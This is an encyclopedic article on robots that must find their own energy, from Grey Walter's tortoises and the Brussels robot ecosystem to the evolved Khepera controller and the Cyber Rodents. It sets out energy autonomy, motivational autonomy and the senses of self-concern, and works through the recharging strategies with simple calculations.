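# Robots that must find their own energy to keep running

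## What it means for a robot to depend on energy it finds

Most robots run on energy that people bring to them. A factory arm draws current from the mains, and a toy car sits still until its owner charges it. Since about 1950, researchers have built a small number of robots that keep running only if they find their own energy supply, which may be a charger, a battery pack or food that onboard bacteria can digest.

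The review *Bioinspired robots can foster nature conservation* gives a practical reason to build such machines. Robots with ordinary lithium-ion batteries do poorly in remote places because people must keep fetching, recharging and returning them. There is also a theoretical reason. In *Self-Concern Across Scales* (2022), the philosopher Matthew Sims argues that researchers usually judge artificial intelligence by tasks that don't matter to the machine performing them, whereas an organism's basic task is to stay alive. The position paper *AGI Needs Hunger* similarly argues that current AI systems face no internal pressure to persist. On this view, a machine that has to find its own energy might come to behave more like an animal, and might even have something at stake.

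### Energy autonomy, motivational autonomy and viability

In 1961 the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda proposed that psychologists study an imaginary robot called the Fungus Eater. It works alone on a distant planet, collecting uranium ore and feeding on a fungus that grows there. All its activity, including thinking, uses energy, and it dies if its store of fungus runs out. Pfeifer and Scheier, in the textbook chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science*, took the Fungus Eater as their model of a complete agent, one that can look after itself in the real world without a human intermediary. They ruled out robots on a power cable, because such a robot's energy supply stays the same whether it drives in circles or stands still all day. A robot with a battery loses charge whatever it does, and only certain actions restore it.

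Energy autonomy is a robot's ability to obtain the energy it runs on without a person supplying it. In *Energetically autonomous robots*, Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues (2006) also required that the robot's tasks use more energy in total than the robot started with, and that the extra come from its surroundings. This condition excludes a robot that just carries a very large battery.

Energy autonomy comes in degrees. A robot that drives itself to a charging station still depends on people to install the station and pay for the electricity. Pfeifer and Scheier distinguished dependence on the environment, such as an animal's need for food, from dependence on other agents, such as a robot's need for its owner to bring a battery. They held that no agent is free of both.

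Motivational autonomy is a robot's ability to decide for itself what to do next, including when to seek energy. A robot can have motivational autonomy without energy autonomy, and vice versa. A planetary rover gets its energy from solar panels, but people on Earth may choose where it drives. A household robot might decide for itself when to stop cleaning and call for help, but still need a person to change its battery. Lowe, Montebelli and colleagues (2010), in *Grounding motivation in energy autonomy*, noted that earlier research had focused on one ability or the other, and set out to study the two together.

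In much ordinary robot software, a single rule determines when the robot recharges. *Mining Energy-Related Practices in Robotics Software* (2021) describes a typical program that monitors the battery and sends the robot to its docking station when the level falls below a threshold. This gives the robot very little motivational autonomy, since a programmer has already decided both what it will do and when.

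A system is viable while it stays within the limits it needs to keep working. For a robot, these limits cover more than energy. *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* (Valenzo, Ciria and colleagues, 2022) also lists working sensors and a suitable motor temperature, and calls the set of states in which a robot's operation is not at risk its viability zone.

A robot can lose the ability to reach its charger well before its battery runs out. Suppose that driving uses one unit of charge a minute and the charger is 20 minutes away. With 19 units left, the robot still runs normally but can no longer get back. In general, a robot with charge *E* that uses *c* units a minute and is *d* minutes from the charger can return only if *E* is at least *c* × *d*. In this example, a fixed rule to turn back at 20 units is therefore safe only within 20 minutes of the charger.

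A robot can also fail by charging too much. Pfeifer and Scheier imagined a robot that collects empty soda cans but charges for so long that more cans pile up than it can ever clear. They called this an irrecoverable deficit, and counted a robot as self-sufficient only if it avoids one. For example, if people drop 10 cans an hour and the robot can pick up 15 an hour, it must spend at least two thirds of its time collecting. A robot that needs half its time for charging falls further behind every day, even though its battery never runs flat.

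### Physical and simulated energy

A robot runs on physical energy when it uses charge or fuel whose loss stops the machine. For example, a small wheeled robot with a one-hour battery might operate in a walled arena with a charging plate in one corner. Driving onto the plate recharges the battery. If the robot doesn't get there in time, the voltage drops, the processor shuts down and the wheels stop. The robot then stays where it is until a person carries it to the plate.

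The same robot could instead draw power from a ceiling cable and keep a counter in its software. The counter starts at 60, falls by one every minute, and resets to 60 when the robot drives onto the plate. At zero, the program ends the trial, records a score and waits for the next start. This counter is simulated energy, a number in software that falls with time and ends a trial, or a controller's turn, at zero, while the machine stays powered.

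Both robots roam and return to the plate within the hour, so a visitor might see no difference between them. But the first robot cannot move on a flat battery, whatever its software. The second stops at zero only because a line of code ends the trial, and it would keep driving if a programmer deleted that line.

The two versions also differ in what drains them. A real battery drains through the motors, the sensors and the processor, and it drains faster on a rough floor or with a worn bearing. Pfeifer and Scheier noted that robots in general lose energy this way whether or not they have any information about the loss. The counter falls only in response to what the programmer thought to include. In the example, it falls only with time, so the second robot can race around the arena without draining it any faster than if it stood still.

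Simulated energy is still useful because researchers can set the rate of loss exactly, change it between trials, and repeat a trial hundreds of times without waiting for a battery to charge. Many experiments also run entirely on a computer, with a simulated robot body. The energy in these experiments is simulated too, no matter how closely the model copies a real battery or fuel cell.

A robot can have both a real battery and a counter for "virtual energy", and the two may reach zero at quite different times. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) gives running out of virtual energy as one possible signal for replacing the program that drives a robot. A new program then takes over while the robot's body keeps running.

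### Controllers, artificial evolution and reinforcement learning

A robot's controller is the program or neural network that turns its sensor readings into actions. A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. In a very small one, each of two light sensors might connect to both motors. Changing the strengths of these four connections can make a robot that drives toward a lamp drive away from it. An engineer can set the strengths by hand, but many of the researchers who studied energy dependence used automatic methods.

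Artificial evolution works on a population of controllers. Each has a genotype, a list of numbers that specifies the controller or how it learns. For the small network above, the genotype would be a list of four strengths. In a typical run, the researcher creates perhaps 50 random genotypes and tests each on a real or simulated robot. Each genotype receives a fitness score, such as the number of minutes the robot kept running, and those with high scores become parents. Crossover makes a new genotype by taking some numbers from one parent and the rest from another, and mutation then slightly changes a few of the numbers at random. The new genotypes form the next generation, which is tested in the same way. Over many generations the scores tend to rise, although nobody specifies how the robots should do the task.

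Usually, one central program compares all the robots' fitness scores and picks the parents, but in embodied evolution the robots pass genotypes directly to each other. The Cyber Rodents, robots that captured battery packs, exchanged controllers this way. A robot that has run out of energy meets few others and passes on few copies of its genotype, so controllers that keep their robots running can spread even if the experimenter sets no fitness score. Bredeche and colleagues report experiments in which pressure from the environment alone drove evolution toward self-sustaining behaviour.

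Reinforcement learning improves a controller while the robot is using it. At each moment the robot is in some state, such as "battery at 30 percent, charger ahead on the left". It takes an action, such as turning left, and receives a reward, a number the designer has assigned to certain outcomes. By trial and error, the learning program estimates which action in each state leads to the most reward over time. The robot can therefore learn to choose a long drive to the charger over standing still, even though the drive itself brings no reward. Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023) used this method to train simplified simulated mobile robots, whose energy decays, to keep their internal state in balance.

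Reward and energy are separate quantities, though they are easy to confuse because designers often reward a robot for recharging. A robot powered by a cable can learn to visit a charger it does not need if each visit earns a reward, and a real battery can run flat while the robot collects plenty of reward for something else. Fitness is also separate from energy, since it may measure energy gained, distance travelled or anything else the experimenter chooses.

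### Three senses of self-concern

Self-concern means that a system's own continuation matters to it. Writers on robots and organisms use the idea in at least three ways, and much of the disagreement about energy-dependent robots arises because they switch between these meanings.

In the behavioural sense, a system has self-concern if it acts to keep itself going. Sims defines the term in nearly the same way, as a system's tendency to respond to disturbances by bringing about states compatible with its continued self-maintenance. An observer can test for this by draining the battery, moving the charger and watching what the robot does. It doesn't matter who gave the robot the tendency. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, drew a matching distinction for autonomy. In what they called behavioural autonomy, an outside designer may decide what the system is and what it is for. They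 warned that words such as "goal" and "concern" are usually loose metaphors in this setting, and cited an author who applied "concern" to a thermostat.

In the organisational sense, a system has self-concern if its activity produces and maintains the system itself. A bacterium is a standard example, because its chemistry builds the membrane that holds that chemistry together. Froese and colleagues called this constitutive autonomy and traced it to the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which came out of theoretical biology in the 1970s. A definition by Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, which *Enacting Plant-Inspired Robotics* quotes, requires a system to manage the flow of matter and energy through itself so that it can control both its own construction and its exchanges with its surroundings. Theorists also call a system precarious if its parts and processes decay unless its own activity keeps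 renewing them.

Theorists disagree about whether autonomy in the organisational sense comes in degrees. Francisco Varela, a founder of the theory of autopoiesis, held that a system either is autopoietic or is not. Froese and colleagues contrast this with Mark Bickhard's view that a system is autonomous to the extent that it actively contributes to its own persistence.

Sims's account links the two senses. His definition describes a tendency in behaviour, but he also argues that in living things this tendency requires a certain organisation, starting with control over the energy that enters and leaves the body. A reader can accept the definition without accepting that argument.

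In the felt sense, continuing matters to a system when it experiences hunger, fear or relief as well as responding to low energy. Sims deliberately leaves such experience out of his account of self-concern, which involves no beliefs, desires or self-awareness. He points out that this self-concern can differ from a person's own concern, since someone may care a great deal about surviving while their ageing body slowly loses its ability to return to a healthy state. Conversely, a person in dreamless sleep feels nothing while their body continues to regulate its temperature.

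### Four questions for each robot

The word "autonomous" in a paper's title settles very little about the robot. Four questions get at the facts underneath.

1. Was the energy physical or simulated? The answer fixes what the robot stood to lose. It also shows whether the costs came from physics or from a programmer's list.

2. Who supplied it? A robot may collect its own fuel, drive to a supply that people maintain, or wait for someone to feed it. Researchers have judged the same machines differently on this point. Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, in *Artificial symbiosis*, credited EcoBot-II, which ran on microbial fuel cells (devices in which bacteria break down food and produce a small current), with a "partial form" of energetic autonomy. The later review *Microbial fuel cells* denied that the first EcoBots had shown energy autonomy, because people still had to feed them.

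3. What happened when it ran out? The Fungus Eater dies. A real robot may stop until a person rescues it, or it may fall idle and start again by itself once enough energy has built up. With simulated energy the trial may end, or another controller may take over the same body. These outcomes are far apart, although papers sometimes use the word "death" for several of them.

4. What comparison did the researchers make? Suppose the robot in the arena returns to its plate every 50 minutes. Its need for charge may have shaped that habit, or a programmer may simply have written a rule to return every 50 minutes, which would work just as well on a robot with a cable. To tell these apart, someone has to run a similar robot without the dependence, or at least change how severe the dependence is and measure what happens to the behaviour.

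## Robots that returned to a charger: from Grey Walter's tortoises to the Khepera

### Grey Walter's tortoises

In December 1949 William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, showed the press two small wheeled robots named Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. He had made them in his home workshop with help from his wife Vivian, and he intended them to recharge their own batteries.

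Walter built the tortoises to test his suspicion that complex behaviour depends less on how many nerve cells a brain has than on how richly they connect. So he gave each one two vacuum tubes, which acted as its nerve cells and amplified signals from a light sensor. Little technical detail about the tortoises appeared in print during his life. In *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003), Owen Holland published notes from about 1960 that explain how the circuit produced each behaviour.

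A single front wheel both drove and steered the tortoise, and the light sensor always pointed the same way as the wheel. In the dark, one motor kept turning the wheel and sensor while another drove the tortoise slowly forward, so it moved in loops and scanned the room. When the sensor met a moderate light, the two amplifiers together boosted the signal enough to stop the steering motor and put the drive motor on full power. The tortoise then ran roughly toward the light, and started scanning again whenever it lost the beam. A bright light gave a signal strong enough to trip a second switch after passing through only the first amplifier. This switch restarted the steering motor, and the tortoise veered away.

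Recharging relied on a side effect of this circuit. As the batteries ran down, the amplifiers boosted signals less, so a lamp that would repel a freshly charged tortoise no longer triggered the turn away, although it could still attract. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and an automatic charger inside a hutch. A charged tortoise would come near the hutch and veer off, but one with a weak battery would run right up to the lamp, enter the hutch and touch the charger, which disabled its motors until the battery was full. The lamp then repelled the tortoise again, and it left.

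In a simple model, the light reaching the sensor falls with the square of the distance *d* from the lamp, and the tortoise turns away when *gL*/*d*² exceeds a threshold *T*. Here *L* is the brightness of the lamp and *g* is the gain, the factor by which the first amplifier multiplies the signal. The tortoise therefore turns away at a distance of √(*gL*/*T*). If a freshly charged tortoise turns away 60 cm from the lamp and the charger is 20 cm from the lamp, the gain has to fall to a ninth of its starting value before the tortoise can reach the charger.

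The same loss of gain from a weak battery would also have shortened the distance from which a tortoise could detect the lamp, because attraction depended on both amplifiers. A tortoise on the far side of the room when its battery ran low might not have found the hutch.

The tortoise's loss of energy itself changed how its circuit responded to light. The robot had no battery sensor and no rule for recharging at a certain level. Walter called the resulting property "internal stability" and considered it important enough to include in the robots' names, which he formed from "electromechanical robots, light-sensitive, with internal and external stability".

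The scheme was sound in principle, but Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever ran with complete success. Walter wrote in his 1953 book *The Living Brain* that the arrangement was far from perfect. He thought most of the tortoises, if left alone, would "perish by the wayside" after using up their energy searching for light or struggling with obstacles and each other. The lamp later set the hutch on fire. The replacement hutch also had a lamp, but nobody fitted a new charger.

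Journalists gave a more favourable account. A 1950 BBC newsreel reported that Elsie ran home to her kennel to recharge whenever her batteries began to fail. Holland studied the film and concluded that someone had almost certainly disabled the steering for the shot in which Elsie heads straight for the hutch. Part of the film also runs at double speed. One newspaper reported that the tortoises charged themselves from the light in the room. The simpler version survives in Carnegie Mellon University's caption to a picture of Elsie, which describes tortoises that danced near the hutch until their batteries ran low and then went in.

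Better evidence survives for one part of the recharging cycle, the robot's entry into the hutch. In long-exposure photographs from about 1950, a candle on Elsie's back traces the robot's path across the floor, and two of them show Elsie entering the hutch. Walter designed the tortoises to stay out when freshly charged, so these photographs would support the recharging scheme only if Elsie's battery was low, and nobody recorded its charge. A document from 1953 or later, which Walter probably wrote or approved, describes the two photographs as "simple goal-seeking". It calls the hutch a feeding hutch but makes no claim about internal stability.

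Most people who saw one of Walter's tortoises saw one built after the original pair, Elmer and Elsie. According to the University of the West of England's *The Grey Walter Online Archive*, Walter's technician W. J. Warren built six new tortoises in 1951, and three of them went on show at the Festival of Britain that year. Elmer and Elsie disappeared at about the same time and were probably scrapped.

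The tortoises ran on batteries, and people supplied the charger and the electricity. A tortoise with a flat battery stopped until someone attended to it. Holland describes no trial with a tortoise whose amplifiers kept a steady gain, so we cannot tell how much the falling battery contributed to Elsie's visits to the hutch.

### The Brussels robot ecosystem

In the early 1990s Luc Steels and colleagues at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel built an arena in which robots had to work for their charge. The animal behaviour researcher David McFarland helped plan it. Steels's *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents* describes small Lego robots, each with rechargeable batteries and a pocket-sized computer. The arena had a charging station under a blue light. The station had two metal disks, one above the other, and each robot had one rod on top and one underneath. When a robot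 drove between the disks, its rods touched them and current flowed into its batteries.

The arena also contained boxes with yellow lamps inside. The lamps drew on the same fixed supply of electricity as the charging station, and when all of them were fully on, they left none for the robots. A robot could dim a lamp by knocking against its box several times, but the lamp then slowly brightened again. Constructor University's *Robot Ecosystem* describes dimming the lamps as work the robots do in return for energy.

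Steels meant the arrangement to force robots to cooperate. While one robot charged, another could keep the lamps dim. He compared this to a pair of birds taking turns on the nest, and planned the experiment so that a lone robot would not survive. But the finished system could run with either one robot or two, so the robots depended on each other less strictly than he had planned. Steels reports that visitors who did not know the design took the robots' behaviour for cooperation, although nobody had programmed any.

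The robots' software had no step at which it chose between working and charging. Six simple behaviours ran at the same time, and each added its own amount to the speeds of the left and right motors:

- moving forward at a default speed
- backing off and turning after a bump
- steering away from obstacles that the infrared sensors detected
- turning toward blue light
- stopping while current flowed in
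- turning toward yellow light

The program multiplied *B*, the difference in blue light between the robot's left and right sensors, by *D*, how far its battery was below full. It added an amount proportional to *B* × *D* to one motor and subtracted it from the other. When the battery was full, *D* was zero and blue light had no effect on steering. As the battery drained, the same light turned the robot more sharply toward the charger. A second quantity scaled the response to yellow light in the same way. It rose when a robot needed charge but the station had little energy to supply, and it fell as the robot dimmed the lamps.

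This has much the same effect as the tortoise's weakening amplifiers, since in both cases a low battery changes how strongly a light attracts the robot. But Steels's robots had a battery sensor and a formula that used its reading, so a programmer could have sent a fully charged robot to the station by feeding the formula a false reading.

The robots parked between the disks and dimmed the lamps without a program for either action. The blue light drew a robot toward the station. If it hit the side, it backed away, turned and approached the light again from a slightly different angle, until it slid into place. The yellow light likewise drew robots to the lamps, where they hit the box, bounced off and drove at it again until the lamp was too faint to attract them.

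Leaving the charger needed no special instruction either. Incoming current cancelled the robot's default forward speed. As the battery filled, it drew less current, and the robot began to roll forward out of the station. The current also dropped if the lamps were drawing too much power. The robot then left with its battery still low and its attraction to yellow light high, and it went to knock against the boxes.

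The robots ran on physical energy that people fed into the arena at a steady rate. Steels reports that the complete system worked, but gives no figures for how long the robots kept going or how often one ran out of power. He also did not compare them with robots that did not need to charge. The Lego machines were prototypes, and his group was still building a sturdier version to run for days at a time.

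### Work, find fuel, refuel

McFarland and Spier (1997), in *Basic cycles, utility and opportunism in self-sufficient robots*, later described the behaviour of such robots as a cycle of working, finding fuel and refuelling. Wawerla's 2010 thesis on robots like Toda's Fungus Eater explains their analysis in detail.

They pictured the robot's condition as a point on a graph, with the energy in its battery on one axis and the money it has earned for its owner on the other. Work moves the point toward more money and less energy. Searching for fuel uses energy and earns nothing. Refuelling restores energy, but the robot may have to pay for it. The robot fails if the point reaches the boundary of the safe region, for instance because its battery is empty.

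A robot need not end each round with exactly as much energy as it had at the start. If it takes in more than it spends, it starts the next round with more. If it spends slightly more than it takes in each round, it will eventually fail, even though every round looks normal. For example, a robot that starts with 100 units of energy, loses 3 units overall per round, and needs 40 to complete a round can complete 21 rounds but will fail in the 22nd. The robot in *Embodied Cognitive Science* fell further and further behind with its soda cans in the same way.

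McFarland and Spier controlled real robots with a rule based on deficits and cues. A deficit is how much the robot lacks of something, and a cue is how strongly its sensors detect a place to get it. The robot multiplies the deficit by the cue for both work and energy, then pursues whichever product is larger. Suppose a robot has an energy deficit of 80 and a work deficit of 30. It detects the charger faintly, with a cue of 0.2, and a work site clearly, with a cue of 0.9. The products are 16 for energy and 27 for work, so it works. If it then passes closer to the charger and the energy cue rises to 0.6, the energy product becomes 48 and it goes to refuel. A robot using this rule will therefore charge early when a charger is near, unlike a robot with a fixed threshold.

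The rule fails when no charger is in range. The energy cue is then zero, so multiplying it by any deficit gives zero, and the robot keeps working until it runs out of energy. Spier fixed this by adding a small constant "ambient cue", which represents the assumption that there is a charger somewhere. A large enough deficit can then always make the robot search for one.

Spier and McFarland also tested the rule in simulation against four others. The first went to the nearest resource, regardless of what the robot lacked. The second went for the resource with the largest deficit, and searched if none was in view. The third used a more elaborate calculation to pick the resource with the lowest cost, and the fourth did the same but went to the nearest resource when the one it had picked was out of view. Spier and McFarland concluded that their own rule did very well in every environment, and that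 only the fourth alternative beat it, in one type of environment. Wawerla, reading the same graphs, thought the fourth alternative did about as well overall, and that the nearest-resource rule did remarkably well for something so simple.

As that last result shows, a robot that ignores its battery can sometimes keep itself going nearly as well as one that attends to it, if resources are close enough together. Long survival is therefore weak evidence that a robot's behaviour responds to its need for energy. The simulations also compared ways of managing energy only among robots that had the same need for it, so they could not show how a robot without that need would have behaved.

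Wawerla also criticized the cycle for including the trip from work to fuel but not the trip back, during which a robot can neither work nor charge, and for not specifying what the robot should do next. Wawerla and Vaughan (2008), in *Optimal Robot Recharging Strategies For Time Discounted Labour*, added that the cue and deficit rule depends only on present conditions, so it ignores what the robot will lose by switching tasks.

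Steels tried to get simulated robots to learn the connection between battery and behaviour. He gave them some basic actions but did not tell them when to use them. The program connected a sensor to an action at random, let the robot run for a while, and recorded its highest and lowest energy levels. If the midpoint between the two was higher than before, the program kept the connection. Andreas Birk, who also worked on the Brussels robots, objected that this method was too slow for a robot whose battery was nearly flat. He proposed adding a faster signal based on changes in power use. A robot that pushes against a wall draws more current, and one that has just reached the charger draws less from its battery. Wawerla notes that Birk published no performance results for this method.

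### Evolving a return to the charger on the Khepera

Walter's circuit and Steels's formulas both made a low battery attract the robot to the charger. In an experiment published in 1996, Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada, in Lausanne, built in no such link, to see whether artificial evolution would produce it. Floreano's *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* describes the experiment in full and extends it. He calls the experiment the first case in which evolution ran entirely on a real mobile robot without human intervention.

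The robot was a Khepera, a two-wheeled machine 55 mm across that weighed 70 g. Eight infrared sensors detected nearby objects, and two of them also measured ambient light. Another sensor underneath measured the brightness of the floor. The robot drove around a walled arena of 40 by 45 cm in a dark room, with a tower of small lamps in one corner. Floreano and Mondada had painted a black patch about 8 cm in radius on the floor under the tower to represent a charger that was still under construction.

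The battery was simulated. A full charge lasted 50 steps of 380 milliseconds each, or about 20 seconds. When the robot crossed the black patch, the program instantly recharged the battery fully. The controller's turn ended when the battery reached zero. It also ended after 150 steps, so that a robot could not go on forever by sitting on the patch.

The controller was a neural network with 12 inputs, one of which gave the battery level. The inputs fed five internal units, which also fed back into each other, giving the network a short memory. The internal units drove two outputs, one for each wheel. Each genotype encoded the network as 102 numbers: 60 for connections from the inputs, 25 for connections among the internal units, 10 for connections to the outputs, and 7 for the units' thresholds. A single Khepera tested all 100 genotypes in the population, one after another.

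At each step the robot earned a fitness of

*V*(1 − *i*)

where *V* is the average speed of its wheels and *i* is the reading of whichever infrared sensor detects the nearest object most strongly. Both run from 0 to 1. A robot that stands still earns nothing because *V* is zero, and a robot pressed against a wall earns almost nothing because *i* is close to 1. Fast driving in open space earns the most. The program added up the fitness from all steps and divided by 150. It gave no fitness at all for steps on the black patch. Neither the formula nor the network contained any information about the charger or where it was.

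The robot ran by itself for 10 days and 240 generations. Fitness and the number of steps the best controllers survived both rose steadily. In the last 90 generations, the best controllers survived longer while spending less time on the patch. The best controller of the final generation drove around the arena without hitting the walls and kept away from the patch until its battery was nearly empty, then went straight there and left at once. Floreano reports that it always arrived with about 2 percent of its charge remaining.

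Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, later gave a figure of about 10 percent. Their figure was for the best robots after 200 generations, which may account for the difference. They also explained the low fitness gained on the patch a little differently, saying that a robot there was too close to the walls to gain more than a small amount.

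### Why charging evolved without a reward

Charging evolved because it gave robots more time to gain fitness, even though they gained none while on the charging patch. Suppose a robot gains an average of 0.6 per step in open space. If it never charges, it runs for 50 steps and gains a total of 30, for a score of 30/150, or 0.20. If it charges often enough to last all 150 steps and spends 10 of them on the patch, it gains 0.6 on each of the other 140, for a total of 84 and a score of 0.56. The second robot has nearly three times the score, so it leaves more copies of its genotype.

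This behavior could evolve gradually. The black patch covered about 3 percent of the floor, so a robot that drove around quickly would sometimes cross it by accident and get extra steps. Any mutation that made these crossings slightly more frequent would raise the score slightly.

The same arithmetic explains why the robot arrived so late. A visit filled the battery to 50 steps however much charge it held, so any charge left on arrival was wasted. A robot that arrives with 25 steps left gains only 25 and needs four visits to last 150 steps. A robot that arrives with one step left, or 2 percent of the battery, gains 49, and two such visits take it to step 148. Fewer visits mean less time in the corner, where it gains no fitness. A robot that arrives one step too late gets no more fitness, so selection also favoured accurate timing. The best controller set off sooner when it was farther from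 the patch, which required combining its position with its battery level. Floreano and Keller compared the network's internal activity to that of "place cells" in a rat's brain, which become active at particular locations.

Evolution selected for survival only to the extent that it led to more fast driving clear of walls. A robot that found the patch and stayed there would have lasted the full 150 steps but scored close to zero. In this respect Floreano and Mondada's robot resembles the working robots of McFarland and Spier, for which fuel was a means of doing more work.

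Two tests showed what the controller was responding to. In the first, Floreano switched off the recharging and started the robot in the middle of the arena with its battery almost empty. It drove to the black patch as usual, then searched the patch thoroughly until its charge ran out. In the second, he moved the lamps to another corner and left the patch where it was. The robot went to the lamps and searched around them in wider loops, again until its charge ran out. Floreano thought it was probably looking for the black surface.

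The robot's evolution can explain its behavior in the first test more simply than desperation can. In every generation, a low battery reading near the lamps had meant that the black patch was close, and contact with the patch had always refilled the battery. A controller that kept circling on the patch while the reading stayed low would have done well under those conditions. With recharging switched off, the reading never rose, so the robot kept circling. The second test shows that the robot could find the charger only by using the lamps.

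A single Khepera could not correct such a mistake because its network did not change during its turn, whereas the later Cyber Rodents could learn while running, using reward signals that had themselves evolved. The Khepera population could still adapt over generations. Floreano moved the lamps to each of the other three corners in turn and continued evolution from generation 240. Even in the two slowest cases, a controller as good as the old best one evolved within 20 generations. Recovery was fastest when the lamps stood in the corner opposite the patch, perhaps because a few changes to the network could reverse the robot's sense of direction. When he later moved the lamps back for one of these populations, its performance dropped only slightly.

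### What the simulated battery left out

Floreano and Mondada calculated that their experiment would have taken six years instead of 10 days if they had used the Khepera's real batteries. That is about 220 times as long, roughly what one would expect if each 20-second charge became a cycle of more than an hour.

When a controller's simulated battery reached zero, the program made the Khepera move at random for five seconds, so that the next controller would start from a new position, and then loaded the next genotype. Because the battery drained only with time, there was no selection pressure to drive in a way that used less energy. Recharging was also instant, whereas a real charger would have kept the robot in the corner for a long time after each visit.

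Floreano and Mondada did not run the same evolution with a battery that never drained. The closest comparison is an earlier experiment that Floreano and Keller also describe, in which the same type of robot evolved to drive through a looping maze without collisions. It had no battery to manage and never developed homing, but the maze had no charger and the network was simpler, so the two experiments are hard to compare. However, the fitness formula gave no reward for being on the patch, so robots with unlimited energy would probably have had no reason to go there and some reason to keep away. The need for energy, even simulated energy, therefore very probably created the habit of returning to the charger. The evidence for this is stronger than it is for the tortoises or the Brussels robots, where people had built in the attraction to the charger's light.

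### Recharging as an engineered routine

Most later engineers who wanted a robot to recharge programmed the behaviour directly instead of letting it emerge. According to Wawerla and Vaughan, by 2008 the standard method in both research and commercial robots was to recharge when the battery fell below a fixed threshold. Some robots used the time since the last charge instead, which is easier to program but less accurate. With either method, the robot normally stayed at the charger until its battery was full.

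Wawerla and Vaughan worked out when a robot should stop working if its owner wants as much valuable work as possible. In their model, a robot earns reward only while it works. A second of work at time *t* is worth *β*^*t*, where *β* is slightly less than 1, so later work is worth less. In one of their simulations *β* was 0.9997 per second, so work lost half its value in about 38 minutes.

Since early work is worth more, the robot should never go back to the charger sooner than it has to. That leaves two sensible choices. It can work until it has exactly enough energy for the trip to the charger, or it can spend that energy on work as well and stop for good. Call the reward from the first work session *R*₀ and the length of a full cycle of work, travel and charging *T*. A robot that keeps returning earns

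*R*₀ + *R*₀*β*^*T* + *R*₀*β*^(2*T*) + … = *R*₀/(1 − *β*^*T*).

A robot that works until its battery is flat earns *R*₀ plus a single bonus for the energy it saved by not returning to the charger. Suppose *R*₀ is 100 and a cycle lasts 77 minutes, so that each session is worth a quarter of the one before. A robot that keeps returning to the charger then earns about 133 in total, so running the battery flat is better only if the bonus is more than 33. That could happen in an urgent rescue or when the charger is very far away.

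The model also shows that a full charge is not always best, because time on the charger delays the work. Wawerla and Vaughan checked the model against a simulated office robot, and the two agreed closely. The model serves the interests of the robot's owner, who wants the work done and does not care how long the robot lasts. Wawerla and Vaughan call this a key difference between robots and animals.

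Recent systems still leave recharging to planners and designers. The Cyber-Physical Systems Lab's *Enabling Symbiosis in Multi-Robot Systems via MARL* (2025) simulates robots that carry loads around a warehouse 60 m square with two charging stations. Each robot runs for about 180 minutes on a charge, to match the endurance of real ones. A central controller assigns tasks and uses reinforcement learning to plan both the work and the charging, while software on each robot handles its route. These robots have very little motivational autonomy, because a program that manages the whole fleet determines when they charge.

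Other robots avoid the wait at the charger by swapping batteries. The Walker S2, a humanoid factory robot that the Chinese company UBTECH presented in 2025, replaces its own drained battery pack with a charged one at a swapping station. It needs no person during the swap, but people designed the procedure and supply the station. The swap is a maintenance routine, much like a robot vacuum cleaner's return to its dock.

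## The Cyber Rodents: how they recharged, learned and exchanged controllers

Floreano and Mondada's Khepera evolved to return to its charger, but its battery was simulated and its controllers could not learn during their turns controlling the robot. In the early 2000s the neurobiologist Kenji Doya, Eiji Uchibe and their colleagues in Japan built small robots called Cyber Rodents. Each could look for real battery packs, learn from experience and pass its genotype to another robot by infrared light.

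Doya and Uchibe wanted to know where reward and emotion come from. They planned to study this by building artificial agents that, like all animals, had to preserve themselves and reproduce, according to Elfwing's *Embodied Evolution of Learning Ability* (2007), a doctoral thesis at KTH in Stockholm that grew out of the project.

In an article for ATR, a research institute in Kyoto, Doya explained why these constraints might matter. Hunger, thirst and pain help an individual survive, while sexual drive, love and sorrow help it reproduce and protect its relatives. Doya thought that more complicated desires, such as for fame or money, also come from these basic ones. In Doya's view, a robot would need something like emotion only if it learned with a high degree of autonomy, and if its performance affected whether it stayed switched on and whether its "species" stayed in production.

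This is a theory about what emotions are for. The experiments could test whether robots under these constraints come to learn from useful rewards, but they did not measure whether a robot felt anything.

### The robot and its battery packs

A Cyber Rodent was 22 cm long and weighed 1.75 kg. It had two wheels and a top speed of 1.3 metres per second. Its main sensor was a wide-angle camera, and a dedicated chip picked out patches of colour in the image. One infrared sensor measured distance, seven more detected nearby objects, and gyros and accelerometers tracked the robot's own movement. The main processor was on board, so the robot could learn without an outside computer.

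The Cyber Rodent recharged from battery packs that lay on the floor with coloured lights on top. The robot had to spot a pack, drive up to it and latch on with a magnetic jaw. Its internal battery then drew charge from the pack. The Brussels robots had one fixed charging station, whereas Doya's group could scatter packs at random.

The Cyber Rodents reproduced only in software. Two robots lined up their infrared ports and copied genotypes to each other, and the number of robots stayed the same. Elfwing believed the Cyber Rodents were the first autonomous robots to combine survival by recharging with evolution by local communication. In 2007 the project had four robots.

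MIT Technology Review's *I, Rodent* (2004) describes the robots at work in Okinawa. Two circled each other in a mating dance, others looked for fresh batteries, and one sat still. Doya called that one lazy because it spent no energy to get a reward, and the magazine added that it probably wouldn't last long.

### Choosing and learning a behaviour

In the most developed version of the system, the software had two levels. At the top, a small neural network used information about the robot's surroundings and energy level to choose between foraging and mating. Each behaviour had its own learning program, which turned sensor readings into wheel movements. The robot therefore had to learn how to reach a battery pack, but evolution shaped its tendency to go after one at a given level of charge. In simulated colonies, evolution of this choice later produced two mating strategies.

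Elfwing's robots learned both behaviours with Sarsa, a standard method of reinforcement learning. The name lists what the program uses in each update: state, action, reward, next state and next action. For every state *s* and action *a*, the program keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward will follow if the robot takes that action. After each step it corrects the estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

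Here *r* is the reward the robot has just received, and *s*′ and *a*′ are the next state and action. The learning rate *α* sets how far the estimate moves with each update. The discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. Both *α* and *γ* lie between 0 and 1.

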